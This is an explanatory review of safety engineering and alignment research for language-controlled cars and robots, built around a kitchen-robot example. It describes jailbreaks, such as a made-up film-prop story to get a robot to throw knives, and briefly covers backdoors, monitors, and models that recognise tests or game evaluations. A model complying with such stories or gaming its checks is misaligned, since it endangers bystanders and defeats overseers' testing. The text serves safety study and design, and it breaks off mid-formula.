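# Safety reviews of foundation models in driving, robotics and embodied agents since 2023

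## Two ways of asking whether a language-controlled machine is safe

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Familiar examples are large language models, which take text and return text. Vision-language models (VLMs) also take images. Researchers had connected language models to robots by 2022, and these machines now include cars that accept spoken requests, robot arms that sort objects on command and mobile robots meant for homes. An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body.

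Safety engineers and AI alignment researchers ask different questions about whether language-controlled machines can be safe. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, architecture and evidence to justify trust in aircraft, cars and medical devices, an approach they call dependable-systems engineering. They ask what could hurt someone in a particular setting, and what shows that the risk is low enough. Alignment researchers study how to get AI systems to act as people intend. They ask whether a model has understood what a person meant, when it should refuse, and whose wishes count when people disagree. Both groups have since published reviews, as have driving, robotics and security researchers who belong to neither.

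*A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reason for the interest. Older robots mostly worked in closed spaces such as factories and laboratories, where operators kept people out and an emergency stop button was enough for most problems. A robot that follows open-ended instructions is useful in a home or a restaurant, where people are within its reach all day. Stopping it there still leaves a stalled machine among people who may need help.

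### Where the model sits

In the most limited arrangement, the model only interprets commands. When a passenger says "take it gently, I feel sick", the model converts this into a setting the car's conventional software already accepts, such as a lower limit on acceleration. That software still plans the route and controls the brakes. Engineers can list every setting the model may produce and have the car reject anything else.

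Other designers use the model as a planner above a conventional controller. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, name SayCan as an early case, in which a language model chose the high-level steps and the robot executed them. In a related system, Code as Policies, a language model wrote small robot programs. A planner told to "clear the table" might list these steps: find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the sink, go back for the plate. A person or a checking program can read that list before the arm moves. But reading it may not be enough, because a step like "put the pan on the nearest free surface" looks harmless even if that surface is a plastic chair.

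The third pattern has no separate controller. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. Li and colleagues treat RT-2, a robot model from Google DeepMind, as the turning point. Its developers represented robot actions as tokens, the units in which a language model writes, and trained the model on web data and robot demonstrations together. Developers are also building VLAs that plan a car's path end to end.

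In the notation of Li and colleagues, a VLA is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

This is the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$, given all observations up to then, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. Each observation contains one or more camera images and, in some systems, readings of the robot's joints and gripper. An action may be a set of joint torques or a small displacement of the gripper. Some VLAs divide each range of movement into numbered bins and predict the bin as if it were a word, while others predict continuous values.

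Most developers train a VLA by behaviour cloning, that is, by imitation. They collect $N$ demonstrations, each with a written instruction, and adjust $\theta$ to minimise the average

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{k} \mid o_{\le t}^{k},\, l^{k}\big)$$

Here $k$ numbers the demonstrations and $T_k$ is the number of time steps in demonstration $k$. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the movements the demonstrator made. It has no term for harm or for the demonstrator's reasons. If nobody recorded a demonstration with a toddler beside the table, the robot data contain no example of what to do about one, and the developer has to hope that general knowledge from web pretraining carries over into the robot's movements. Sometimes it does, and this generalisation is the main attraction of VLAs.

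Many VLAs also predict a chunk of several future actions from a single observation, which makes the robot's motion smoother but its replanning less frequent. If a child walks up in the middle of a chunk, the model cannot take the child into account until it receives the next observation.

The three patterns differ in what an engineer can inspect. An interpreter produces settings and a planner produces steps, and an engineer can read both. A VLA doesn't have to produce anything between the camera image and the motor command, so any outside check has to work on the movement itself. A later section describes the runtime guardrails that do this. Real products may well mix the patterns, with one model planning and another moving the arm.

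### The engineers' question

Suppose a company wants to sell a wheeled household robot with one arm, and a customer tells the robot to clear the table. The table holds plates, a glass of water, a hot pan, a box of pills and a half-finished jigsaw puzzle. A two-year-old is in the room.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by three safety engineers at the University of York, describes how safety engineers would proceed. They begin with the hazard, which the paper defines as a situation that could give rise to harm. Here, one hazard is a hot pan in the gripper above a spot where the child can reach, and the harm is a burn.

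Engineers then look for causes using several standard methods. In a fault tree analysis, they start from the hazard and reason downwards. For example, the pan is over the child because the arm took that path and the person detector missed her, and the detector missed her because a chair blocked the camera. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start with a component fault, such as a worn gripper pad or a dead sensor, and trace its effects upwards. In a hazard and operability study, they consider deviations from the intended function, such as the robot letting go too early, moving too fast, or picking up something other than a dish.

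All of this depends on specifying an operating environment. For a self-driving car, that means road layout, speed limits and weather. For the table-clearing robot, it might mean a flat indoor floor, ordinary lighting, objects under two kilograms, and children who may be present and unsupervised. McDermid and colleagues imagine one humanoid robot in two workplaces to stress that a new environment means starting the safety analysis again. In a care home, the robot would touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its contact force and concentrate on the integrity of the control software. In a factory, the people at risk would probably be maintenance staff, and the most important control might be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

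The engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards and their causes. One requirement, with invented numbers, could be that the arm must stop within 0.2 seconds if a person comes within one metre while the gripper holds anything hotter than 50 °C. The engineers also try to design the system so that no single failure leads to a hazard. If the VLA and the person detector share one camera, a smear of grease on the lens can make both fail, so the company would want a second sensor of another type.

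The company then gathers evidence, including measured stopping times, the fault trees, trials in mock kitchens, and records of how often the detector misses a small child. It assembles this evidence into a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. For the robot, the top claim would be that it clears tables acceptably safely in homes of the kind described. Below that, each hazard would have its own sub-claim, supported by tests and analyses. A regulator may use the case to decide on approval, and people independent of the developers examine it, with more independence where the possible harm is greater.

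A machine controlled by a foundation model can move the pan over the child even when every motor, sensor and line of code is working, because the model's training led it to move that way. Safety engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. They call the study of hazards that arise without a failure the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, and the car industry now has a standard for it.

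### The standards and their current editions

Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The oldest of those for cars is ISO 26262, on functional safety. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, such as a faulty chip applying the brakes, but not how well a system performs when it is working correctly. The current edition is the second, published in December 2018, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018). A new edition is under way, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, is due to go to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

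ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF; 2022, still in its first edition), covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency can be in the specification, when nobody wrote down what the car should do in some situation, or in performance, when a working camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both of those standards to AI inside the vehicle. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter form of document than a full international standard. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on product or process. It instead offers principles for building a project-specific assurance argument and leaves hazard analysis to the two older standards. Its scope includes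 AI outside the vehicle where it affects the vehicle's safety, but excludes the development of that AI. The exclusion could matter for voice-controlled cars, because it would seem to apply to a language model running in a remote data centre. The first edition, of December 2024, is current, and by June 2026 ISO had marked it for revision.

UL 4600, from the American body UL Standards & Engagement, covers the safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists what the case has to address and leaves the choice of technical methods to the maker. The third edition appeared in 2023.

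For robots, the main reference is ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and came out in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the firms that integrate robots into workplaces. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO still lists it in its catalogue, with a note that it is to be revised, but its content has moved into the new ISO 10218, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. An engineer starting work in 2026 would therefore consult ISO 10218 first.

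Neither document covers the robot at the kitchen table. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes service robots to which the public has access and household consumer products. ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, although its principles may be useful elsewhere. The closest fit is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014), which includes "mobile servant robots". By June 2026 its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final draft.

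If the company gave its robot legs, the emergency stop would create a new hazard, because a machine that balances falls over when someone cuts the power. An ISO working group is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, with publication planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). In the same report, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, places humanoids on the border between the industrial and service standards. The project's title refers to industrial mobile robots, so the standard may not help much with a household product either.

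Researchers have not filled the gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety (collisions, falls and hardware faults), and fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or ethics. He also found that research lags in adapting the key safety standards to the new technology.

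### The alignment question

An alignment researcher looking at the same kitchen would start with the instruction "clear the table". They would ask whether the robot understood what the customer meant, whether it should do what this person says, and whose values it should follow if the people in the house want different things. Each question concerns a different kind of failure, and the reviews do not always distinguish between them.

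Instruction misinterpretation means acting on a reading of a command that its giver did not intend, with no attacker involved. For example, a robot told to clear the table might put a half-finished jigsaw back in its box when the customer only wanted the dishes gone. There is some evidence that the wording of instructions causes problems. Kojima and colleagues describe an experiment by Karnik and co-workers, who had VLMs generate varied and difficult instructions for robot models. State-of-the-art models often failed or behaved unsafely on them. The experiment does not isolate misinterpretation, since a robot can also fail by reading an instruction correctly and fumbling the grasp.

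A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a teenager tells the robot that they are shooting a film, that the knives are rubber props, and that it should clear the table by throwing them towards his sister. If the robot complies, it causes harm by doing exactly what the speaker wants. Li and colleagues explain that robots are exposed to jailbreaks because the language part of a recent VLA is typically an existing open-source language model, with weaknesses that attackers already know how to exploit in chatbots. The definition also assumes that the model has some safety training to get around. A model that learned its movements purely by imitation may have very little, in which case the teenager could get the same result without the story about the film.

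Value specification is the task of stating the values or rules a system is to follow, in a form it can use. Suppose a grandmother wants a household robot to leave her pills on the table where she will see them, while her son, who bought the robot, wants them locked away because of the toddler. The instructions are clear and nobody is attacking the robot, but someone still has to write a rule for whose wish prevails. OpenAI's Model Spec is a published attempt at such rules for chatbots. As McDermid and colleagues summarise it, it contains broad objectives (benefit humanity, reflect social norms, comply with the law), firmer rules (protect privacy, respect creators' rights) and default behaviours, and it serves mainly to guide developers. It would give a robot designer limited help with the pills, because "reflect social norms" does not settle a disagreement between a mother and her son, and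 the designer would still have to turn any answer into constraints on a gripper.

The quickest way to tell these cases apart is to ask who objects afterwards. In the jigsaw case, the person who gave the command objects. In the knives case, everyone else does, and in the pills case, somebody objects whatever the robot does.

The car standards, which have the most developed vocabulary, also treat these cases differently. A misread command looks like a performance insufficiency, so SOTIF analysis could plausibly cover it. A jailbreak falls outside, because ISO excludes from that standard both cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". An engineer could therefore complete a SOTIF analysis of a language-controlled car without considering jailbreaks, which would have to be handled under a security process. Robot makers have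 a partial counterpart in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which includes cybersecurity requirements where they affect the safety of industrial robots, according to The Robot Report. The dispute over the pills is harder to place. SOTIF does cover gaps in the specification, but an engineer who finds one still has to ask somebody what the specification should be. The spoiled jigsaw may never enter the analysis, since this kind of engineering has traditionally counted physical harm, mainly to people.

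### Four questions for the reviews

The reviews in the following sections use different vocabularies and often cite different literatures. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Which harms do the reviewers count? A list that stops at collisions and excessive force includes the burn and leaves out the jigsaw. Others add privacy, or harm that depends on what an object is, such as bleach in a drinking glass.
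2. Where do they locate the cause? For the same burn, one reviewer may point to a broken sensor, another to thin training data, an ambiguous sentence, an attacker, or a rule that nobody wrote. The remedy usually follows from this choice, so it deserves more attention than it tends to get.
3. What evidence do they accept? A machine-learning researcher may be content with a success rate on a simulated benchmark. A safety engineer would ask how those simulated kitchens relate to the homes in the safety case, and what happens in the runs that failed.
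4. Whom do they trust to have set the goal correctly? In most certification work it is the manufacturer, through the specification. In jailbreak research it is the developer, whose safety training defines what counts as a violation. In work on misread commands it is the user, whose intention is the standard of success. Work on value specification has to argue for its answer, because who sets the goal is the point in dispute.

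## Safety engineers compare their methods with frontier AI safety

Within six months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, specialists in verification and validation, the field that checks critical software, were asking which of their methods would work on a language model. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 370 references to find out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*. Verification checks that a system meets its design specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. For example, a robot arm that stops within 0.2 seconds of detecting a person, as specified, passes verification, but it fails validation if it also stops whenever a cat walks by and so never finishes its task.

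### Which software checks carry over

Huang and colleagues sort the weaknesses of language models into inherent issues, attacks and unintended bugs. Inherent issues are shortcomings that more data and better training may slowly reduce, such as factual errors and faulty reasoning. In August 2023 they told five chatbots that Adam's wife is Eve and his daughter is Alice, and asked who Alice is to Eve. Four wrongly answered "granddaughter". Attacks include poisoned training data and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Unintended bugs are developers' mistakes, such as a fault in an open-source library that may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of ChatGPT's paying subscribers. Huang and colleagues also count bias as an unintended bug, because better training data could remove it.

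This scheme would class a misread command as an inherent issue and a jailbreak as an attack, but it has no obvious place for the family's disagreement about the grandmother's pills. The reviewers come closest to that case in their chapter on regulation and ethical use, where they accept that technical means may not be enough to align a model's use with human interests.

Their account of automated testing has the same gap. A test needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is correct. The reviewers treat the model as one function, $M$, and a human's response as another, $H$. For each input $x$, the oracle checks whether $M(x)$ is similar enough to $H(x)$, and the model passes if a large enough share of test cases satisfies the oracle. This works when people would respond similarly. The pills example has two versions of $H$, one for the grandmother and one for her son, so the robot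 will fail against one of them.

Language models are also awkward to test in practice. A tester can brighten a photograph in small steps and see when an image classifier changes its answer, but there is no comparable small step between "clear the table" and "tidy up". A language model can also give different outputs for the same input, so an engineer who sees the robot leave the jigsaw alone once has learned only a little about how likely it is to do so again.

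Formal verification offers a mathematical guarantee over a whole range of inputs, and it transfers worst of all. One technique, randomised smoothing, starts from a classifier $f$ and builds a steadier one, $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big)$$

The engineer adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the input $x$ many times and takes the most frequent answer, $c$. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, $g$ will provably give the same answer for every input within a certain distance of $x$. For text, the noise can be randomly masked words. A certificate like this could show that a small classifier treats "put the pan down" and "set the pan down" alike, but not whether putting the pan down there is a good idea.

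Other verification methods track ranges of values through a network layer by layer. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical for a model with billions of parameters. They recommend black-box methods, which need only the model's inputs and outputs, but in 2023 they found none that scaled to large language models.

The reviewers are more hopeful about monitoring a model while it runs, because this does not require a full proof and a deployed model will meet situations that its training data lacked. A typical monitor scores each input for familiarity and flags those that score below a threshold. The leading methods base the score on the uncertainty of the model's predictions, but the reviewers warn that a confident prediction can still be wrong. For safety-critical systems, they suggest a monitor that checks the output against a safety property, which someone must specify beforehand, and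 corrects the output if necessary.

The 2023 survey found no work on runtime monitoring for large language models, but such work now exists. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, cites several methods, including RvLLM, which uses domain knowledge in its runtime checks, and Pro2Guard, which aims to intervene before an AI agent does something unsafe.

### Relying on the system around the model

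Most of the techniques Huang and colleagues review target the model itself. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International prefer a safety argument that assumes as little as possible about the model. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, where the goal is assurance of the AI component itself.

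Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers normally need to understand a critical component's behavior almost completely before relying on it, and that nobody understands a large neural network that well. Testing cannot make up for this, they say, because no feasible number of tests can demonstrate the very low failure rates that critical systems require. They therefore want engineers to surround the model with simpler components, called guards, and to base the safety argument on those.

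In the kitchen, a guard might read a thermometer in the gripper and a distance sensor, and hold the arm still whenever the gripper is hot and someone is within a metre. It would do this regardless of why the model proposed the movement. Similarly, a speed limit on the arm while it holds a blade would stop it from throwing a knife, even if the model proposed the throw because the teenager had told it the knives were rubber props. Safety training, by contrast, has to withstand every new story that a user invents.

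But the guard still has to locate the child, which usually takes a trained vision model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, treating the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and looking for ways to depend less on machine-learned perception, for example by using diverse sensors. Harm also has to be defined as something the guard can measure. Temperature and distance are easy to measure, but no sensor reading shows whether the family has finished with a jigsaw or is halfway through it. Strict guards can also create hazards. If the arm freezes whenever the toddler is near, the hot pan stays on the table within her reach.

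*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), a later paper by the same pair, restates their position more bluntly. It argues that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what engineers need. The argument is strong for a burn, where the family needs a working guard more than a model with good values. For the jigsaw and the pills, the guard still has to get its instructions from somewhere, which raises the alignment question again.

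### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues at York try to connect the two kinds of work. They call the safety of a general model at its developer "upstream" and the safety of a product in its context of use "downstream". They compare the two in a table, which is condensed below.

| | Downstream safety | Upstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying science | Tracing how faults, failures and intended functions lead to harm | Evaluating what a model can do and shaping it over successive versions |
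| Finding risks | Hazards in the place of use, with their causes and effects | Levels of capability and their possible impact on society |
| Controlling risks | Redundancy, diversity and well-built critical components | Testing, red teaming, feedback and safeguards such as input filters |
| Lessons for the other side | Analyse risk in context and avoid single points of failure | Understand the model's capabilities and keep evaluating as it changes |

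Red teaming means having people try to make a model misbehave. The York researchers suggested the entry for upstream science themselves. They knew of no earlier proposal and offered theirs to start a discussion.

The difference is clearest in the developers' safety frameworks as of January 2025. Google DeepMind's framework listed capabilities that would call for extra precautions in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A safety engineer would not class any of these as a hazard or a failure mode. McDermid and colleagues liken them to what aviation engineers call particular risks, which are single events with far-reaching consequences. For example, when an aircraft engine bursts, the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

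The same framework included a level at which the developer would make a safety case for keeping the number of incidents below some limit. The York researchers found this odd, because for harms that severe any number above zero seems too many. They suggest a more charitable reading, in which an "incident" is an occasion when a guardrail has to intervene. Several guardrails would then have to fail before anyone was harmed, and the developer could learn from the near misses.

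A base model could pass every test on bioweapons and still, once installed in a kitchen robot, move a hot pan over a child. The closest engineering practice to evaluating a model without a product is the "safety element out of context" in ISO 26262, which lets a supplier analyse a component before anyone knows which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues find this difficult even for simple parts. One of them advised on an electric motor that a car maker might fit at every wheel, only at the rear, or in a mixture of arrangements. Covering all the possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a foundation model has far more possible uses than a motor.

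### From general means of failure to one robot instruction

To pass knowledge downstream, McDermid and colleagues at York start from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that alignment researchers know well. Two of its problems are distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike its training data, and reward hacking, where it earns a high training score without doing what its designers wanted. McDermid and colleagues argue that both are general ways failures arise, like metal fatigue in machinery, rather than specific failure modes. An engineer who knows that metal fatigues can't predict from that alone which bracket will crack.

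They propose treating such problems as "deviation classes" and working out how each would appear in a particular application. For a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, distributional shift becomes a set of checks on whether Germany uses signs that France lacks, whether shared signs have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance. For the kitchen robot, reward hacking might mean learning to sweep everything onto the floor because it is rewarded for a bare tabletop.

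McDermid and colleagues add that it may be more effective to draw the deviation classes from the results of developers' model tests, red teaming and field tests. Product engineers could then look for those deviations in their own setting. The York researchers doubt that people can do this by hand as fast as models change. They suggest tools that inject simulated deviations into a model, and perhaps using general-purpose AI to search for deviation classes.

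The established way to apply such ideas is the hazard and operability study, in which guidewords, first used for flows in process plants, prompt engineers to think of deviations. Four of these words, applied to "clear the table", give results like these:

| Guideword | Meaning | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Not provided when intended | The robot leaves the hot pan behind, or fails to stop when the child runs up |
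| Commission | Provided when not intended | It packs away the jigsaw, or starts clearing because a voice on television asked for it |
| Too much | Excessive flow, pressure or similar | It squeezes the glass until it breaks, or swings the pan too fast |
| Other than | The wrong thing | It puts the pan on a plastic chair, or tips the pills into the bin with the leftovers |

These few lines cover many problems that a list of broken parts would miss, and they cover misread instructions fairly well. The guideword "commission" helps the team identify packing away the jigsaw as a deviation if they have written down that the robot's function is to remove dishes. If the specification says "remove all objects", packing away the jigsaw is the intended function, so there is no deviation to find. A careful team might still notice the problem, because the guideword prompts someone to ask what the customer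 would not want cleared, but they would then have to count a spoiled jigsaw as a harm worth recording.

The guidewords help the team identify the effects of a jailbreak, but not its cause. The team can list the thrown knife under "commission" or "too much" and respond with a speed limit. But the guidewords only describe what the arm does, so they don't point to the teenager's story about the film, which caused the throw. The team also can't estimate how often this will happen, as it would for a worn gripper, because once the teenager has found a story that works, he can use it every day and post it online.

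The method cannot settle the dispute over the pills. The son considers it an error of omission if the robot leaves them on the table, while the grandmother considers it an error of commission if the robot takes them away. The team can record both in its worksheet, but the guidewords give it no basis for choosing which to prevent.

The team would also miss a model that behaves well because it has learned to recognise a test, which is another concern in alignment. The robot would do nothing wrong in the mock kitchen, so the team would have nothing to record.

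What the team can examine with the guidewords also depends on the architecture. If the robot uses a planner, the team can apply them to the list of steps and ask what happens if the list includes something other than dishes. A VLA lets the team apply them only to the movement, so it may not be able to tell a misunderstanding from a clumsy grasp.

A longer list of guidewords might reveal more cases, but it would not remove the main uncertainty, which McDermid and colleagues raise in a footnote about their own proposal. They write that the idea of a deviation works "up to a point" for conventional systems because those systems have a narrow scope and engineers can say precisely what a deviation departs from. They call the extension to general-purpose AI speculative and say it needs conceptual and empirical work. The caveat seems right, because an analyst has much less to measure a deviation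 against when the instruction is "help around the house" than when it is "remove the dishes."

### How many clean trials would be enough

Suppose the engineers settle on a definition of failure and want to show that failures are rare. They run $n$ independent trials and see none. If the true probability of failure per trial is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

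$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean trials, the engineers can claim a failure rate below about 1%. McDermid and colleagues mention targets of at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If each trial is clearing a table and takes 20 minutes, that is a million hours, or about 114 years for one robot running day and night. If the robot fails once, the engineers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

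The formula also assumes the trials resemble real use. Three million runs in ten mock kitchens are weak evidence of safety in a kitchen with a low table and a dog. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the engineers must justify counting the earlier runs. Simulation makes the required number of trials feasible, but the safety case must then justify relying on the simulator.

McDermid and colleagues compare that target with the jailbreak success rates in developers' evaluations, which were in the tens of percent when they wrote in January 2025. A rate of 20% is 200,000 times one in a million. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because a jailbreak rate counts successes among deliberate attacks, and most commands to a kitchen robot are not attacks. McDermid and colleagues recognise that the comparison has limits, adding that acceptable risk depends on the context of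 use.

Some invented numbers show how much it matters whether a model and its guard fail together. Suppose one command in 10,000 is an attempted jailbreak and 20% of attempts succeed. The model then accepts 20 dangerous commands per million. If an independent guard misses one in 100 of those, 0.2 per million get through, which meets the target. But if the guard is a second language model, and half of the jailbreaks that work on the first also work on the second, 10 per million get through, which is ten times the target.

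### When one AI vouches for another

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two systems fail in the same way at the same time, for instance because they run the same software. McDermid and colleagues use the concept against a proposal from researchers who work on advanced AI. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer might offer:

- inability, where the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting;
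- control, where existing measures prevent such an outcome;
- trustworthiness, where the model could cause a catastrophe but robustly behaves as intended;
- deference, where an AI adviser at least as credible as human decision-makers judges the model safe.

Developers would move along this list as models become more capable. McDermid and colleagues already have doubts about inability, because it depends on how good the red team was and nobody can fully inspect a model with billions of parameters. Their main objection is to deference, because two supposedly different models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations. A guardrail made by fine-tuning the model it is meant to check may also share that model's limitations. They would want the adviser to be a different model trained on different data, and they add that a model might learn to game its evaluation.

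They also compare deference to the halting problem. Computer scientists have proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This comparison is the weaker of their two objections, because an adviser only has to judge one model for one purpose and can rely on statistical evidence. A company can investigate the common-mode objection by giving both models the same attacks and counting how often both fail, though showing that joint failures are very rare would again take a very large number of trials.

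McDermid and colleagues prefer another suggestion from the same paper, in which the developer presents a safety case, a red team presents a risk case against it, and a regulator hears both. The red team might still share the developer's blind spots, but it has a reason to look for them.

### A safety case in four parts

The York paper ends with a sketch of a single safety case that has room for both kinds of work. The design, credited there to the then unpublished *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* by Habli and colleagues, has four modules, each with its own claims and evidence.

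The AI ethics argument treats safety as one principle among several, alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. It has to justify the trade-offs between risks and benefits, and the people affected or their representatives have to accept those trade-offs. The pill example belongs in this argument, where the family's disagreement can finally be documented. The argument requires a justified decision but doesn't provide a method for reaching one.

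The AI system safety argument covers the whole machine and its surroundings. For the kitchen robot, it would cover the hazard of the hot pan, the second sensor, the guard on the arm and human oversight. Bloomfield and Rushby would want the overall safety case to rely mostly on this module.

The purpose-specific model argument covers models that a company has trained and tested for a particular job, such as detecting people or clearing tables. It would include evidence that the robot leaves jigsaws alone. The general-purpose model argument covers the underlying foundation model, including its capabilities and guardrails, and relies mainly on evaluations and red teaming. Evidence about jailbreaks would start in this module, but evidence about the speed limit that stops the knife belongs in the system argument.

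It is less clear who would write the general-purpose module. The maker of a household robot may have downloaded an open-source language model from a developer it has never spoken to. Any tests that developer published probably cover harmful text but not physical hazards such as knives. Fine-tuning on robot demonstrations may also have changed the model since those tests. The robot maker would have to repeat much of the work, and it may lack the expertise.

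McDermid and colleagues see a similar division among regulators. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can assess an AI system that plans ships' voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to study risks outside shipping. The researchers propose that national AI regulators deal with direct uses of general-purpose models and with risks that cross sectors, such as every transport booking system failing at once. The national regulators would also advise sector regulators, which would report any problem that extended beyond their sector.

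## Value alignment in the automotive AI standard, tested on voice-controlled driving

Under the York safety case, the maker of a product has to vouch for a general-purpose model that another company trained. Carmakers that want to offer voice-controlled driving are in this position. Many of the best-known language models are closed, so they run on the developer's own servers, and customers can send and receive text but cannot inspect or retrain the model.

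In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined how far the car industry's standards would help with value alignment. The four researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, built a safety argument around the value alignment measures in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles. They then tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source voice-control system.

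### What the standard means by value alignment

ISO's definition, as Feakins and colleagues quote it, requires an AI system's behaviour to be "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". These two requirements can conflict, and the definition has no rule for when they do. For example, if a passenger says "drive as fast as you can", a car that obeyed would follow the passenger's plain intent, but a cyclist ahead would object.

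The definition is also very broad. Read literally, it covers even a camera's failure to detect a pedestrian against low sun, which engineers already handle under ISO 21448. Calling that failure a value alignment problem as well would not help them find a remedy.

Some alignment researchers define value alignment differently. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 articles, defines it as an ongoing process in which humans and autonomous agents express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings, within the cognitive limits of both. A carmaker could in principle test for ISO's version before selling a car, but testing for the review's version would never quite be finished, because the people in the car and their wishes change.

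The standard gives little guidance on either. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on value alignment in it. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft shows a clause of about a page called "Alignment of intention". The clause is in an annex that ISO labels informative, which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The standard is also unlikely to include instructions for language models, because ISO says it is mainly about machine learning and does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

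### Five measures for a model the carmaker cannot open

Feakins and colleagues match each of five value-alignment measures from ISO/PAS 8800 to a current technique for language models. A carmaker using a closed model can do much more on its own with some of these measures than with others.

Adversarial testing is much the same as red teaming. The model's developer does it first, looking for harmful capabilities, and the carmaker can do it again with its own prompts. The carmaker's testers could claim to be police officers and order the car through a red light, or play a recorded command from a phone on the back seat. They need only the ordinary interface, but without the model's parameters they cannot directly compute the most effective attacks. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer decides to replace the model.

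Robustness testing checks whether the system still performs well when the input varies. Here too, the carmaker can do nearly all the testing itself. It can have people with different accents say "pull over" in fifty ways, with rain on the roof and a child shouting, and count how often the car does the wrong thing. Feakins and colleagues specify that the task should be well defined, as "stop the car" is, so a request like "make the journey nicer" probably doesn't qualify.

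An ethical framework sets out whose interests count and how to trade them off. Feakins and colleagues point to published frameworks, including the BIG argument. The carmaker can write one without access to the model. For instance, the carmaker would have to decide how much inconvenience other road users should bear when a passenger says "I am really in a hurry now". The framework affects the car only after somebody turns it into instructions or limits.

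Value specification can supply those instructions. For a language model, Feakins and colleagues take it to mean a system prompt, a standing text that the company deploying the model places before every user's message. The carmaker controls this text completely and can change it in an afternoon. But the prompt relies on the same model whose behaviour is in doubt, a problem that Feakins and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They acknowledge that system prompts have had some early success elsewhere, but regard them as untested in safety-critical settings. A later section covers written rules for robots, which are a more elaborate form of the same idea.

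Reward modelling is the measure that a closed model mostly puts out of reach. In the usual version, developers show people two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$ and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model $r$, to predict the choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

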